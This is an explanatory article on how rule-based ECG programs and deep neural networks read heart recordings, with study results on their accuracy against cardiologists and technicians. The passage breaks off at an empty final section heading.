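# Deep learning on ECG recordings: when it outperformed engineered features and why clinicians held back

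## How doctors and rule-based programs read an ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is quick, cheap and painless, and doctors use it to find irregular rhythms, heart attacks, thickened heart muscle and many other problems. Computers have read ECGs since about 1960. For most of that time, rule-based programs measured features that experts had chosen, such as the heart rate or the width of a particular wave, and compared the measurements with fixed limits. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from large numbers of labelled examples) on the raw recording, without experts deciding what to measure.

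Two common claims about the move to deep learning are at best partly right. One is that the networks beat the features that experts had engineered. The other is that clinicians held back because the networks were black boxes, meaning that nobody could explain how they got from recording to answer in terms a doctor could check. To judge these claims, it helps to know what the older programs do, because the networks had to beat them and because they had already given doctors decades of experience with a computer's reading at the top of the page.

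### What the recording shows

Each heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. A faint trace of the impulse reaches the skin, and the ECG machine plots its voltage against time. The standard hospital ECG lasts about ten seconds and has 12 leads. Here "lead" means the voltage difference between two points on the body, or between one point and an average of others, rather than a wire. Lead I, for instance, is the difference between the left arm and the right arm. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6) show the same beats from different angles, so damage to one wall of the heart tends to appear in some leads and not in others.

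A normal beat starts with the P wave, a small bump that appears as the impulse crosses the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex follows as the impulse crosses the ventricles, the large chambers that do most of the pumping. It is a tall, narrow spike that lasts about 80 to 100 milliseconds (ms) in adults. The T wave, a broad, low hump, marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Doctors also look at three stretches of the tracing. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS and normally lasts 120 to 200 ms. The ST segment, between the QRS and the T wave, should be roughly level with the baseline. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS to the end of the T wave.

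A cardiologist usually begins by checking the heart rate, whether the rhythm is regular, and whether a P wave comes before every QRS. A long PR interval points to slow conduction between the upper and lower chambers. A wide QRS suggests that the impulse is taking an abnormal route through the ventricles, and a very tall one may mean thick muscle. An ST segment that rises in several neighbouring leads can mean a blocked artery. The cardiologist then interprets these findings in light of the patient's age and symptoms and, if one is available, an older ECG.

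Even a perfect reader would miss some diagnoses, because an ECG doesn't always show them. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), the manual for one of the most widely used rule-based programs, cites a study of 391,208 people with heart attacks. In 30,759 of them, about 8%, the first ECG in the emergency department was normal.

### From signal to measurements

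The earliest program measured the ECG without making a diagnosis. Janice Jenkins recounts that Hubert Pipberger, in a project for the US Veterans Administration, used a digital computer to find the P, QRS and T waves, mark where each began and ended, and measure the intervals. He and others later ran these measurements through decision trees to make diagnoses. A second generation of programs then used statistical methods. By 1982, an ECG machine running the 12SL program produced an interpretation at the bedside in under ten seconds.

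The order in which programs process an ECG has hardly changed. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of three American professional societies, divided the process into five steps: acquire and filter the signal, find the beats and build a typical beat for each lead, locate where each wave starts and ends, measure the waves, and classify the result.

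Filtering removes signal that didn't come from the heart. A heart that beats 60 times a minute repeats its pattern once a second, so its signal contains nothing slower than 1 Hz. Heart rates below 40 beats a minute are uncommon, so the practical lower limit is 0.67 Hz. Anything slower is probably baseline drift caused by breathing, sweat or a loose electrode. Interference at 50 or 60 Hz usually comes from mains electricity. The QRS complex also briefly contains that frequency, so GE's machines model the steady hum and subtract it instead of removing the frequency entirely.

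A badly designed filter can produce false signs of a heart attack on an ECG. Some filters shift the slow parts of a signal in time relative to the fast parts, which bends the ST segment much as a blocked artery would. GE Healthcare cites an emergency department study in which such a filter caused clinically significant distortions in 93% of rhythm strips, the continuous tracings that staff print to follow the heartbeat. The 12SL program avoids the problem by running its filter forwards and then backwards over the whole ten-second recording, so that both sides of each QRS change alike.

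Many users set the machine to print nothing above 40 Hz because the trace looks cleaner. That setting doesn't affect the 12SL program, which always analyses frequencies up to 150 Hz. The program's trace therefore has more noise and taller QRS peaks than the printout the doctor reads.

Next the program finds every QRS complex. Errors here affect every later step; mistaking each T wave for another QRS, for example, would double the measured heart rate. Using all 12 leads at once helps because a beat that is nearly flat in one lead is usually clear in another. The program then separates the dominant kind of beat from others, such as extra beats that start in the ventricles. It takes the average or median of the dominant beats in each lead, which largely cancels out random noise.

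On the typical beat, the program marks where the P wave, the QRS and the T wave begin and end, then identifies the individual waves inside each. According to ManualsLib's *12SL Wave Measurement*, 12SL finds the points where the signal crosses the baseline and counts what lies between them as a wave only if its area is at least 160 microvolt-milliseconds, about a twenty-fifth of one small square on ECG paper. This produces a table of amplitudes, durations and areas for each lead. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* counts 782 features per ECG from 12SL and 702 from a rival University of Glasgow program. These are the engineered features in the debate over neural networks, and there are far more of them than the handful a doctor measures by eye.

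### From measurements to a diagnosis

The last step applies criteria to the table. Atrial fibrillation (AF), for example, is a common rhythm disorder in which the atria quiver instead of contracting. It raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants (blood thinners) for it. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) defines AF as an irregular rhythm that arises above the ventricles, with no discernible P waves. A human reader can work with that definition, but a program needs a number for "irregular" and another for "discernible". Much of the trouble programs have with AF comes from those two numbers.

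A classic criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber, is the voltage rule that Sokolow and Lyon published in 1949. The rule adds the depth of the S wave (the downstroke that ends the QRS) in lead V1 to the height of the R wave (the main upstroke) in V5 or V6, whichever is taller. A total of 3.5 millivolts or more suggests hypertrophy. But the voltage at the skin depends on more than the muscle. Kligfield and colleagues explain that it falls with distance from the heart and changes with the tissue in between, and that a filter that cuts too many high frequencies makes the R wave look smaller than it is. Someone with thick heart muscle and a thick chest wall may therefore not reach 3.5 millivolts.

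Some criteria combine several findings, and a program can get each part nearly right and still fail. In complete heart block, no impulse gets from the atria to the ventricles, so the P waves and QRS complexes occur independently. To diagnose it, a program has to find all the P waves, including those hidden by a QRS complex or T wave, and then detect that independence. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) describes a 50-year-old woman who saw her family doctor because of dizziness. Her ventricles were beating 35 times a minute. The machine printed "first degree" block, a mild delay, with a slow heart rate, but she had complete block and later needed a pacemaker.

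Some of these rules are published in detail, and others are not. GE's guide devotes over a hundred pages to its criteria, but Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that describes in detail how a standard ECG machine detects AF, and could only say what the method probably was. Katoh and colleagues complain that manufacturers keep many of their algorithms to themselves, which makes it hard to work out why a measurement went wrong. So although a rule-based program can be explained in principle, a doctor at the bedside often has no explanation available.

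A corrected QT interval shows how a small slip in measurement travels through to the diagnosis. A long QT is a warning of dangerous rhythms, but the interval shortens naturally as the heart speeds up, so doctors adjust it for rate. Bazett's formula divides the QT by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. Suppose the QT is 400 ms and the beats come 0.64 seconds apart, about 94 a minute:

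corrected QT = 400 / √0.64 = 400 / 0.8 = 500 ms

If the program marks the end of the T wave 20 ms late, the corrected QT becomes 420 / 0.8 = 525 ms instead of 500. The division turns a 20 ms error into a 25 ms one, and the magnification increases with heart rate. At the same rate, a true QT of 350 ms gives a corrected value of about 438 ms, which is normal, but the same error raises it to about 463 ms, above the usual limits of 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. The result also depends on the formula. The Glasgow program reports the corrected QT by four methods, according to *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*. One of them, Fridericia's, uses a cube root and turns the original 400 ms into 464 ms rather than 500.

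An error of 20 ms is easy to make because the T wave fades into the baseline with no sharp edge. According to Katoh and colleagues, programs often misplace the end of the T wave and the start of the P wave, which causes, among other problems, false reports of a long QT.

### Measuring how good a reader is

A small table of real counts is enough to define the few standard measures needed to compare ECG readers. The counts come from a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, as summarised in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*. Half the patients had the type of heart attack that raises the ST segment.

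| Program's reading | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test flags, here 58 of 100, or 58%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 100%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 58 of 58, or 100%. Unlike the other two, PPV falls as the condition becomes rarer.

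The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. Here it is 2 × 0.58 × 1.00 / (0.58 + 1.00) = 0.73, while the ordinary average is 0.79. AUROC suits a model that outputs a graded score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random sick person scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that outputs only yes or no produces many ties. If each tie counts as half, this program's AUROC is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79.

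The program in the table was very cautious. When it missed a heart attack, it most often reported that poor data quality prevented interpretation or noted an unconfirmed abnormality.

### How often the programs are wrong

The best comparison of rule-based programs with doctors is probably still *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991), which tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs. The study's strength is that its reference diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG, so a program couldn't score well merely by agreeing with doctors. There were 382 control patients, and the others had thickened ventricles, heart attacks, or both.

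The programs classified a median of 69.7% of cases correctly, against 76.3% for the cardiologists. The programs correctly identified fewer of the people without disease (91.3% against 96.0%) and also missed more of the disease. Their median sensitivity was 58.8% against 71.7% for heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, and 56.6% against 63.9% for left ventricular hypertrophy. But the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists, and the typical cardiologist gave the same answer on a second reading of the same ECG only about 82% of the time.

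In the European comparison, programs that classified by statistical methods generally did better than those with fixed rules, although the study's design may have favoured the statistical programs. Both kinds started from engineered features, so already in 1991 there was some reason to think that letting data set the criteria could help, even when people chose the features. The sample contained no group with rhythm disorders, so the study does not cover AF.

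Newer estimates of the error rate range from about 2% to about 39% because the teams counted different things. Katoh and colleagues had experts reread 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups in Japan and judged 1,108 automatic readings (2.2%) inappropriate. Most people at a check-up have a normal heart, and a normal ECG is the easiest kind to read correctly.

By contrast, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found that one device misread about 39% of ECGs. They studied 526 adults in Poland who had reported cardiovascular complaints. Missed findings and false alarms were about equally common. Trained medical students made the first reading, and two cardiologists checked it without seeing the machine's version. The study covered only one device and a small sample, and its counts don't quite agree (208 wrong readings in one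 place, 193 in another). It also judged the device against a human reading of the same trace, a weaker standard than the one Willems and colleagues used. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) nevertheless cite the 39% figure in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* when they set out the limits of conventional reading.

Ordinary hospital practice falls somewhere in between. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 12SL's first report with the doctor's final one for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Doctors had changed 31.3% of the reports. Any change to the text counted, even rewording, so this is not an error rate. The data are more useful for showing the trend and what doctors object to. The share of reports changed fell unevenly from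 42.2% in 2011–2012 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the program came in. Better software may explain much of that drop, though doctors also differ in how much they edit.

These objections are fairly consistent with the other studies. Doctors rejected 44.6% of the program's reports of an old or new infarct (heart muscle damage from a heart attack) in the front wall of the heart, and 32.0% of those in the lower wall. In the Japanese check-ups, too, false heart attack readings were the most common error, at 29.3% of all errors. Katoh and colleagues suggest that developers draw the criteria a little wide because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. One 37-year-old man with no symptoms received a reading of acute heart attack at an employment check-up.

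Errors in reading the QT interval run in both directions. The Los Angeles doctors added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports, more than any other term, so the program also failed to flag intervals that doctors thought too long.

### The trouble with atrial fibrillation

A wrong AF reading can put someone on a drug that causes bleeding. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs that a program had labelled AF and found that 442 (19%) were wrong. Lindow and colleagues did the same for every primary care patient in one region of Sweden over six months. The program had reported AF or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 (9%), giving a PPV of 91%. The error rate was much higher for flutter (27 of 80) than for AF (62 of 908).

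Both teams looked only at ECGs that the program had flagged, so they measured PPV but learned nothing about the cases it missed. Among 272 consecutive wrong readings from a Japanese heart clinic, 51 were AF cases the program had missed, and Katoh and colleagues mention patients who went untreated for years because a machine had printed "normal sinus rhythm".

Doctors check the program's readings, but they don't catch its errors as reliably as one would hope. The Swedish team found the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 false alarms. In 36 of those 77, the doctor had accepted the mistake, and 12 patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed. In the nine cases where someone consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the error.

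Part of the reason is that the printed reading sways the person checking it. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which trainee doctors interpreted ECGs with or without the computer's reading. Seeing the reading raised their accuracy from 53% to 68% when the computer was right, and lowered their accuracy from 57% to 48% when the computer was wrong. In the more recent *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 primary care doctors read smartwatch ECGs, and their odds of misreading a case of AF were about 32 times as high when the automatic reading was wrong. Clinicians often distrust these programs, but this general distrust seems to give them limited protection against a particular wrong reading.

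Extra beats caused about half of the Swedish errors. They make the rhythm irregular, which meets the first half of the AF definition, and the P waves that should rule AF out are small and easily lost in noise. Programs can also miss AF when the quivering atria produce ripples large enough to be counted as P waves. Katoh and colleagues identify P-wave recognition as a primary factor in diagnostic accuracy and note that it is sometimes difficult even for experts.

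## A neural network trained on raw recordings of twelve heart rhythms

A rule-based program that misses a P wave carries the mistake into every later step. An end-to-end network is trained to compute the rhythm directly from the voltages, with no separate step for finding P waves.

The best-known network of this kind came from Stanford University and iRhythm Technologies, which makes the Zio monitor, a patch worn on the chest for up to two weeks. The patch records a single lead, close to lead II of a hospital ECG. Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017) described a first version in a preprint, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) published a larger version in Nature Medicine, in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*. The 2019 network sorts recordings into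 12 classes: ten abnormal rhythms, normal (sinus) rhythm, and noise.

### From 6,000 voltages to 23 answers

The monitor takes 200 samples a second, so a 30-second recording is a row of 6,000 numbers. The network receives only these numbers, without the patient's age or any marks showing where the beats are.

The first of its 34 layers is a one-dimensional convolution. It slides a short row of weights, the filter, along the recording. At each position it multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products:

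y[t] = b + w₀·x[t] + w₁·x[t+1] + … + w₁₅·x[t+15]

Here x is the recording and y is the result. Training sets the 16 weights w and the constant b. Sixteen samples last 80 ms, about as long as a narrow QRS complex.

A made-up filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 gives −1, 2, −1 on a lone spike (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so it responds most strongly where the spike sits. On a steady slope (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) it gives zero everywhere. It therefore picks out sharp peaks and ignores slow drift in the baseline. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter responds to a spike wherever it falls in the recording.

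The first layer has 32 filters and so produces 32 rows of results. In later layers, each filter reads all the incoming rows together, with 16 weights for each row:

yⱼ[t] = bⱼ + Σ_c Σ_i w_{j,c,i} · x_c[t+i]

where j numbers the filters, c runs over the incoming rows and i runs from 0 to 15. Between convolutions, the network replaces every negative value with zero. Without that step, a long stack of convolutions could do no more than one big weighted sum.

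Most of the layers sit in 16 residual blocks of two convolutions each. A block adds a correction to its own input:

output = x + F(x), where F(x) = conv₂(r(conv₁(r(x))))

The function r rescales the values to a standard range and then sets the negative ones to zero. If a block has nothing useful to add, F(x) can stay near zero and the input passes through unchanged. Hannun and colleagues found these shortcuts useful once the network had more than eight layers. The 34 layers are the 32 convolutions in the blocks, one convolution at the start and a final layer of a different type.

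Every second block halves the number of positions. Eight halvings divide the length by 256, turning 6,000 samples into 23 positions of 1.28 seconds each, with about half a second left over. Over the same blocks, the number of filters grows from 32 to 256. Each halving also widens the stretch of recording that a filter covers. After the seventh, neighbouring positions are 128 samples apart, so a filter 16 positions wide spans about ten seconds. That is long enough to include many beats, which matters because AF and complete heart block are patterns across beats rather than the shape of a single beat.

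The last layer turns the 256 numbers at each position into 12 scores, one for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_12))

With only three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network computes a set of probabilities 23 times per recording, so its output can show that a patient went from sinus rhythm into AF and roughly when.

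### Training on technicians' labels

The network starts with random weights and can't classify rhythms until it is trained on labeled recordings. For the training data, certified ECG technicians marked where each rhythm began and ended in 91,232 recordings from 53,549 patients, with one technician per recording. MIT-BIH, the public collection that most earlier researchers had used, covers 47 patients.

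For each recording, the training program measures how far the network's probabilities are from the technician's labels. The measure, or loss, is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(rᵢ)

where n is the number of intervals (23 here) and p(rᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to the correct rhythm in interval i. An interval adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

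Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that one weight, and the learning rate, η, sets the step size. To find the derivative for an early layer, the program works backwards from the output and multiplies together a factor for each layer on the way. In a deep network this product can shrink to almost nothing, and the early layers then stop improving. The shortcuts help here too, because the derivative of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 keeps the product from vanishing when F′(x) is small.

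The team trained the network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight, starting at a learning rate of 0.001. They set aside the recordings of a tenth of the patients (8,761 recordings) as a development set, and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the loss on that set had not improved for two passes through the training data. They updated the weights after every 128 recordings, or roughly 640 times per pass. During training they also set a random fifth of the values between layers to zero, which discourages a network from relying on a few of them.

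Hannun and colleagues chose the number of layers, the filter width and the 12 classes, partly by systematic search and partly by hand, but they did not specify what the network should measure in a heartbeat. They also tried recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier parts of the signal, but dropped them because they were much slower and no more accurate.

Most people are in sinus rhythm most of the time, so a random sample of recordings would have contained hardly any of the rare rhythms. The team instead picked patients whose iRhythm reports already listed a given rhythm, and took extra recordings of the rarest rhythms. Those reports came from an older program whose output a technician had checked, so an episode that both missed would have had little chance of getting into the data.

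### The network against the average cardiologist

The test set had 328 recordings, each from a different patient and none from a patient in the training data. Nine cardiologists, eight of them specialists in rhythm disorders, formed three committees of three. Each committee discussed a third of the recordings and agreed on the labels. The six cardiologists not on a recording's committee also labelled it, each working alone. The team scored the network and the individual cardiologists against the committee's labels.

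The network had an average F1 of 0.837 for identifying which rhythms were present in each recording, against 0.780 for the average cardiologist. Scoring each interval separately, which also penalises errors in a rhythm's start or end, gave the network 0.807 and the average cardiologist 0.753.

Sensitivity is harder to compare because anyone can raise it by flagging more intervals. So the team set the network's threshold for each rhythm so that its specificity matched the cardiologists' average. At those thresholds, the network was more sensitive than the average cardiologist for all 12 classes. For AF, which here includes atrial flutter, the network found 86.1% of affected intervals and the average cardiologist found 71.0%, both at a specificity of 94.1%.

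| Rhythm | Specificity of both | Sensitivity, cardiologists | Sensitivity, network | F1, cardiologists | F1, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF or flutter | 0.941 | 0.710 | 0.861 | 0.686 | 0.831 |
| Severe heart block | 0.981 | 0.731 | 0.858 | 0.761 | 0.808 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.983 | 0.408 | 0.487 | 0.564 | 0.693 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.996 | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.681 |
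| Sinus rhythm | 0.859 | 0.901 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.933 |

The table gives sensitivities per interval and F1 scores per whole recording. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

The preprint had reported almost the same advantage with about 27,000 fewer recordings. Using 64,121 recordings and 14 classes, Rajpurkar and colleagues found an F1 of 0.809 for the network and 0.751 for the cardiologists. Both scores were about 0.03 higher in the 2019 paper, probably in part because its classes were easier to tell apart. It merged AF and atrial flutter, which the first network often confused, into one class and two serious kinds of heart block into another.

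Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, is among the most dangerous of the 12 and the only one for which the network's F1 on whole recordings was lower than the average cardiologist's (0.681 against 0.769). At its ordinary setting, the network had a higher sensitivity than the average cardiologist (94.1% against 78.4%), but it also raised more false alarms, which lowered its F1. Hannun and colleagues reviewed 16 recordings that the network had wrongly labelled ventricular tachycardia and found that the committee had labelled ten of them idioventricular rhythm. That rhythm also starts in the ventricles and differs only in being slower than 100 beats a minute. Seven of the ten included stretches at or above that rate.

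They calculated that counting those seven as ventricular tachycardia would give the network an F1 of 0.82, above the cardiologists' 0.77. Their reasoning about the rhythms is sound, but the calculation is one-sided because they looked for committee errors only where the network had disagreed with the committee, and compared the network's new score with the cardiologists' old one.

### What "cardiologist-level" means here

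Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their algorithm outperformed cardiologists. Two years later, the published paper's abstract called its performance "similar to that of cardiologists", a claim the data support better.

One reason for caution is the reference standard. When two of the individual cardiologists labelled the same interval, they agreed only 72.8% of the time. The committee's verdict was the best available, but it was still a reading of the same trace, unlike the outside evidence that Willems and colleagues used in 1991. A cardiologist who disagrees with the committee on an ambiguous recording may therefore not be wrong. The network also tended to make the same mistakes as the cardiologists, such as confusing supraventricular tachycardia with AF. Hannun and colleagues' explanation is that 30 seconds from one lead often doesn't contain enough information to identify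 the rhythm. This limit also affects the cardiologists, who in a clinic could look at the rest of the recording.

The test set was also small. It had 328 recordings across 12 classes, so some classes had few examples. The 94.1% sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia is what detecting 16 of 17 cases would give. The team published confidence intervals for the network's AUROC in each class but not for its F1 scores. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) notes the missing intervals and the lack of independent prospective tests. It concludes that the result is best read as evidence that the network matched cardiologists under study conditions, not as proof of superiority in routine practice.

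The mix of recordings matters even more. Because the team had deliberately packed the test set with rare rhythms, they warned that the F1 scores would not carry over to the general population. They also warned that running the network along a long recording would produce a considerable number of false alarms. Even a high specificity can allow many of them, because fourteen days contain 945,000 intervals of 1.28 seconds. If the network wrongly flagged ventricular tachycardia in 0.4% of those intervals, as its specificity of 0.996 in the table implies, a patient who never had the rhythm would collect roughly 3,800 false flags. The true number would probably be much lower, since most of an ordinary recording is easier than the test set, and false flags tend to come in clusters that a reader can dismiss together.

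The paper also does not show whether the network beats engineered features. The team compared it with doctors and did not run any rule-based program on the 328 recordings. The preprint cites older studies in which computers did badly, including one in which only about half of the computer's reports of an abnormal rhythm were correct, but those studies used other recordings and other software. Hannun and colleagues argue that experts know only a fraction of the informative features, which may be true, but their main experiment did not test this. They came closest when they retrained the same design on data from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, where it scored among the best entries but did not beat them all.

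iRhythm paid for the labelling, and two of the authors worked there. The team made the code and the test recordings public, so others can check the scores, but access to the training data requires a licence from the company.

### From 30 seconds to two weeks

iRhythm did not wait for the paper. Innolitics' *Zio AT ECG Monitoring System, ZEUS System*, a summary of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record, shows that the agency cleared an iRhythm monitoring system with a deep-learning rhythm classifier in August 2018, over four months before publication. In the company's current software, according to Innolitics' *ZEUS Platform (FG0501US)*, technicians still review the network's findings and can edit them before a doctor receives the report. So the network took over from the older program, and the human check stayed.

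*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial in England that used this arrangement. The trial randomised 5,040 people aged 65 or over, all at raised risk of stroke and with no diagnosis of AF, to usual care or to a Zio patch sent by post. The paper cites the 2019 figures as evidence for the algorithm, but the commercial version recognises 13 abnormal rhythms instead of ten, so it can't be quite the same network.

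*Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) reports that after two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group had a recorded diagnosis of AF, against 5.4% of the others. Strokes were about equally common, at 2.7% and 2.5%, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Because it compared a patch with no patch, it also can't show whether a network reads the patch's recordings better than the older software did.

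A neural network can also filter out false alerts from a simpler detector. Some patients have a small monitor under the skin that checks for AF for years and sends alerts to the clinic, and many of these alerts are false. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* cites false-positive rates of 46% to 86% over one month, depending on why the patient had the implant. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, a study with 135 analysable patients, an AI filter that reviewed one device's AF alerts kept every true episode and removed 72.6% of the false ones. Such a filter would help clinics a lot even if it never found an episode that the simpler detector had missed.

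### DeepRhythmAI against technicians

Technicians are the expensive part of long-term monitoring. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025), Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues tested whether a model could send its findings straight to a doctor without a technician. The model, DeepRhythmAI, belongs to the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, which employed some of the authors. It analysed recordings from 14,606 American patients who had worn a two-lead monitor for an average of 14 days. In ordinary clinical work, 167 technicians had already reviewed the same recordings using a program based on engineered features.

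DeepRhythmAI works in stages, unlike the end-to-end Stanford network. One network first finds the QRS complexes and marks the stretches that are too noisy to read. Several others then label each beat using the raw signal and the detected beats, and some of them also use the trend in heart rate. A last step translates the beat labels into rhythms. The order is much the same as in a rule-based program, but trained networks do most of the steps.

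The 211,010 days of recording were too much to label by hand, so the researchers had a program search randomly chosen patients' recordings for each type of rhythm and cut out 34-second strips wherever the model, the technicians or both had reported it. Panels of three, mostly cardiologists, then labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing which method had flagged each one. The main question was how often each method missed a critical rhythm throughout a patient's recording. Critical rhythms included atrial fibrillation or supraventricular tachycardia of at least 30 seconds, ventricular tachycardia of at least ten seconds, long pauses and complete heart block.

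The model's sensitivity for critical rhythms was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The model missed a critical rhythm in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed one in 44.3. The gap was largest for complete heart block, where the model found 96.4% of cases and the technicians found 52.6%.

However, the model raised more false alarms than the technicians, at 12 per 1,000 days of recording against 5. Johnson and colleagues equate this to one false critical finding in every six recordings for the model and one in every 14 for the technicians. They consider this acceptable because a doctor can dismiss a false alarm in a strip but can't find an episode that nobody has flagged. Overall F1 was nearly equal, at 82.7% for the model and 81.5% for the technicians. The model's advantage is therefore that it errs in the safer direction, which suits a screening step, rather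 than that it makes better use of the signal overall.

The sensitivities are probably a little too high for both the model and the technicians, because an episode that both missed never became a strip and so counted against neither. The comparison between them still holds, but it doesn't only compare a network with engineered features, because the technicians relied on their own attention as well as their software. Johnson and colleagues think both contributed to the misses. The technicians' risk of missing a critical rhythm was about 8 times the model's in recordings of one or two days and about 18 times in recordings of eight days or more, which suggests that people tire when they have more data to review. A different program, or fewer recordings per technician, might have narrowed the gap.

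The study also didn't establish how much the extra findings matter. *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, a follow-up on the same patients, raises the question of whether those findings explained the complaint that led to monitoring or were incidental.

Ventricular tachycardia was again the weak spot. DeepRhythmAI found 98.0% of the cases and the technicians 64.4%, but only 27.2% of the model's reports were correct, against 67.7% of theirs. For AF, 82.3% of the model's reports were correct, and its F1 was 90.0%, about the same as the technicians' 89.7%. Consumer devices also detect AF better than other rhythms. In *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a review of smartwatches and patches, Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026) call automated detection of rhythms other than AF a key challenge, and cite a sensitivity of only 25% for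 typical atrial flutter in a smartwatch's single lead. Flutter waves are often very small in that lead.

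## Engineered features and networks compared on the same data

The Stanford study left open whether a network learns anything that a good set of engineered features would miss. Answering this requires training one model on the features and another on the raw signal, then scoring both on the same test recordings, which several teams have now done. The features perform better than deep learning's reputation would suggest, though on some tasks they do much worse than the networks.

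### Two million ECGs from Brazil

The largest comparison uses recordings from the Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais, a public service in Brazil. Staff at local clinics record a 12-lead ECG of 7 to 10 seconds and send it to a centre where a cardiologist writes the report. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,322,513 of these ECGs, from 1,676,384 patients, to detect six abnormalities. The three rhythm abnormalities are AF, sinus bradycardia (a normal rhythm that is too slow) and sinus tachycardia (a normal rhythm that is too fast). The other three are first-degree block, which lengthens the PR interval, and left and right bundle branch block, in which one ventricle receives the impulse late and the QRS widens.

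The network uses the same kind of residual blocks as the Stanford one, but it takes in 12 rows of numbers, one per lead, and has four blocks instead of 16. The team had about 25 times as many recordings as the Stanford group, yet this smaller design gave the best results on their validation data. They also replaced the softmax at the end with a sigmoid, which gives each abnormality its own probability:

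p(abnormality k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k))

Softmax probabilities have to add up to one, which makes no sense for a patient who has both AF and a bundle branch block.

Labeling the recordings took more work than building the network. The cardiologists had written their reports as free text, so the team trained a separate program to extract the diagnoses. The team also ran the University of Glasgow's rule-based program over every recording. They accepted a diagnosis if the cardiologist and the Glasgow program agreed, and threw out many that contradicted the program's measurements, including 7,361 of the cardiologists' diagnoses of sinus bradycardia in recordings where the program had measured more than 50 beats a minute. Medical students, supervised by a cardiologist, spent several months deciding the diagnoses for the remaining 34,512 ECGs. Although the network learned from the raw signal, its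 training labels depended partly on a rule-based program.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their network on 827 ECGs, each labelled by two or three cardiologists. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.87 for AF to 1.00 for left bundle branch block. It matched or beat trainee doctors and medical students on all six abnormalities, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. A cardiologist attributed 12 of its 20 mistakes to measurement errors, such as reporting bradycardia at heart rates slightly above 50. The network had learned the limit of 50 only approximately, whereas a program that calculates the heart rate can apply it exactly.

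### Three tasks on one archive

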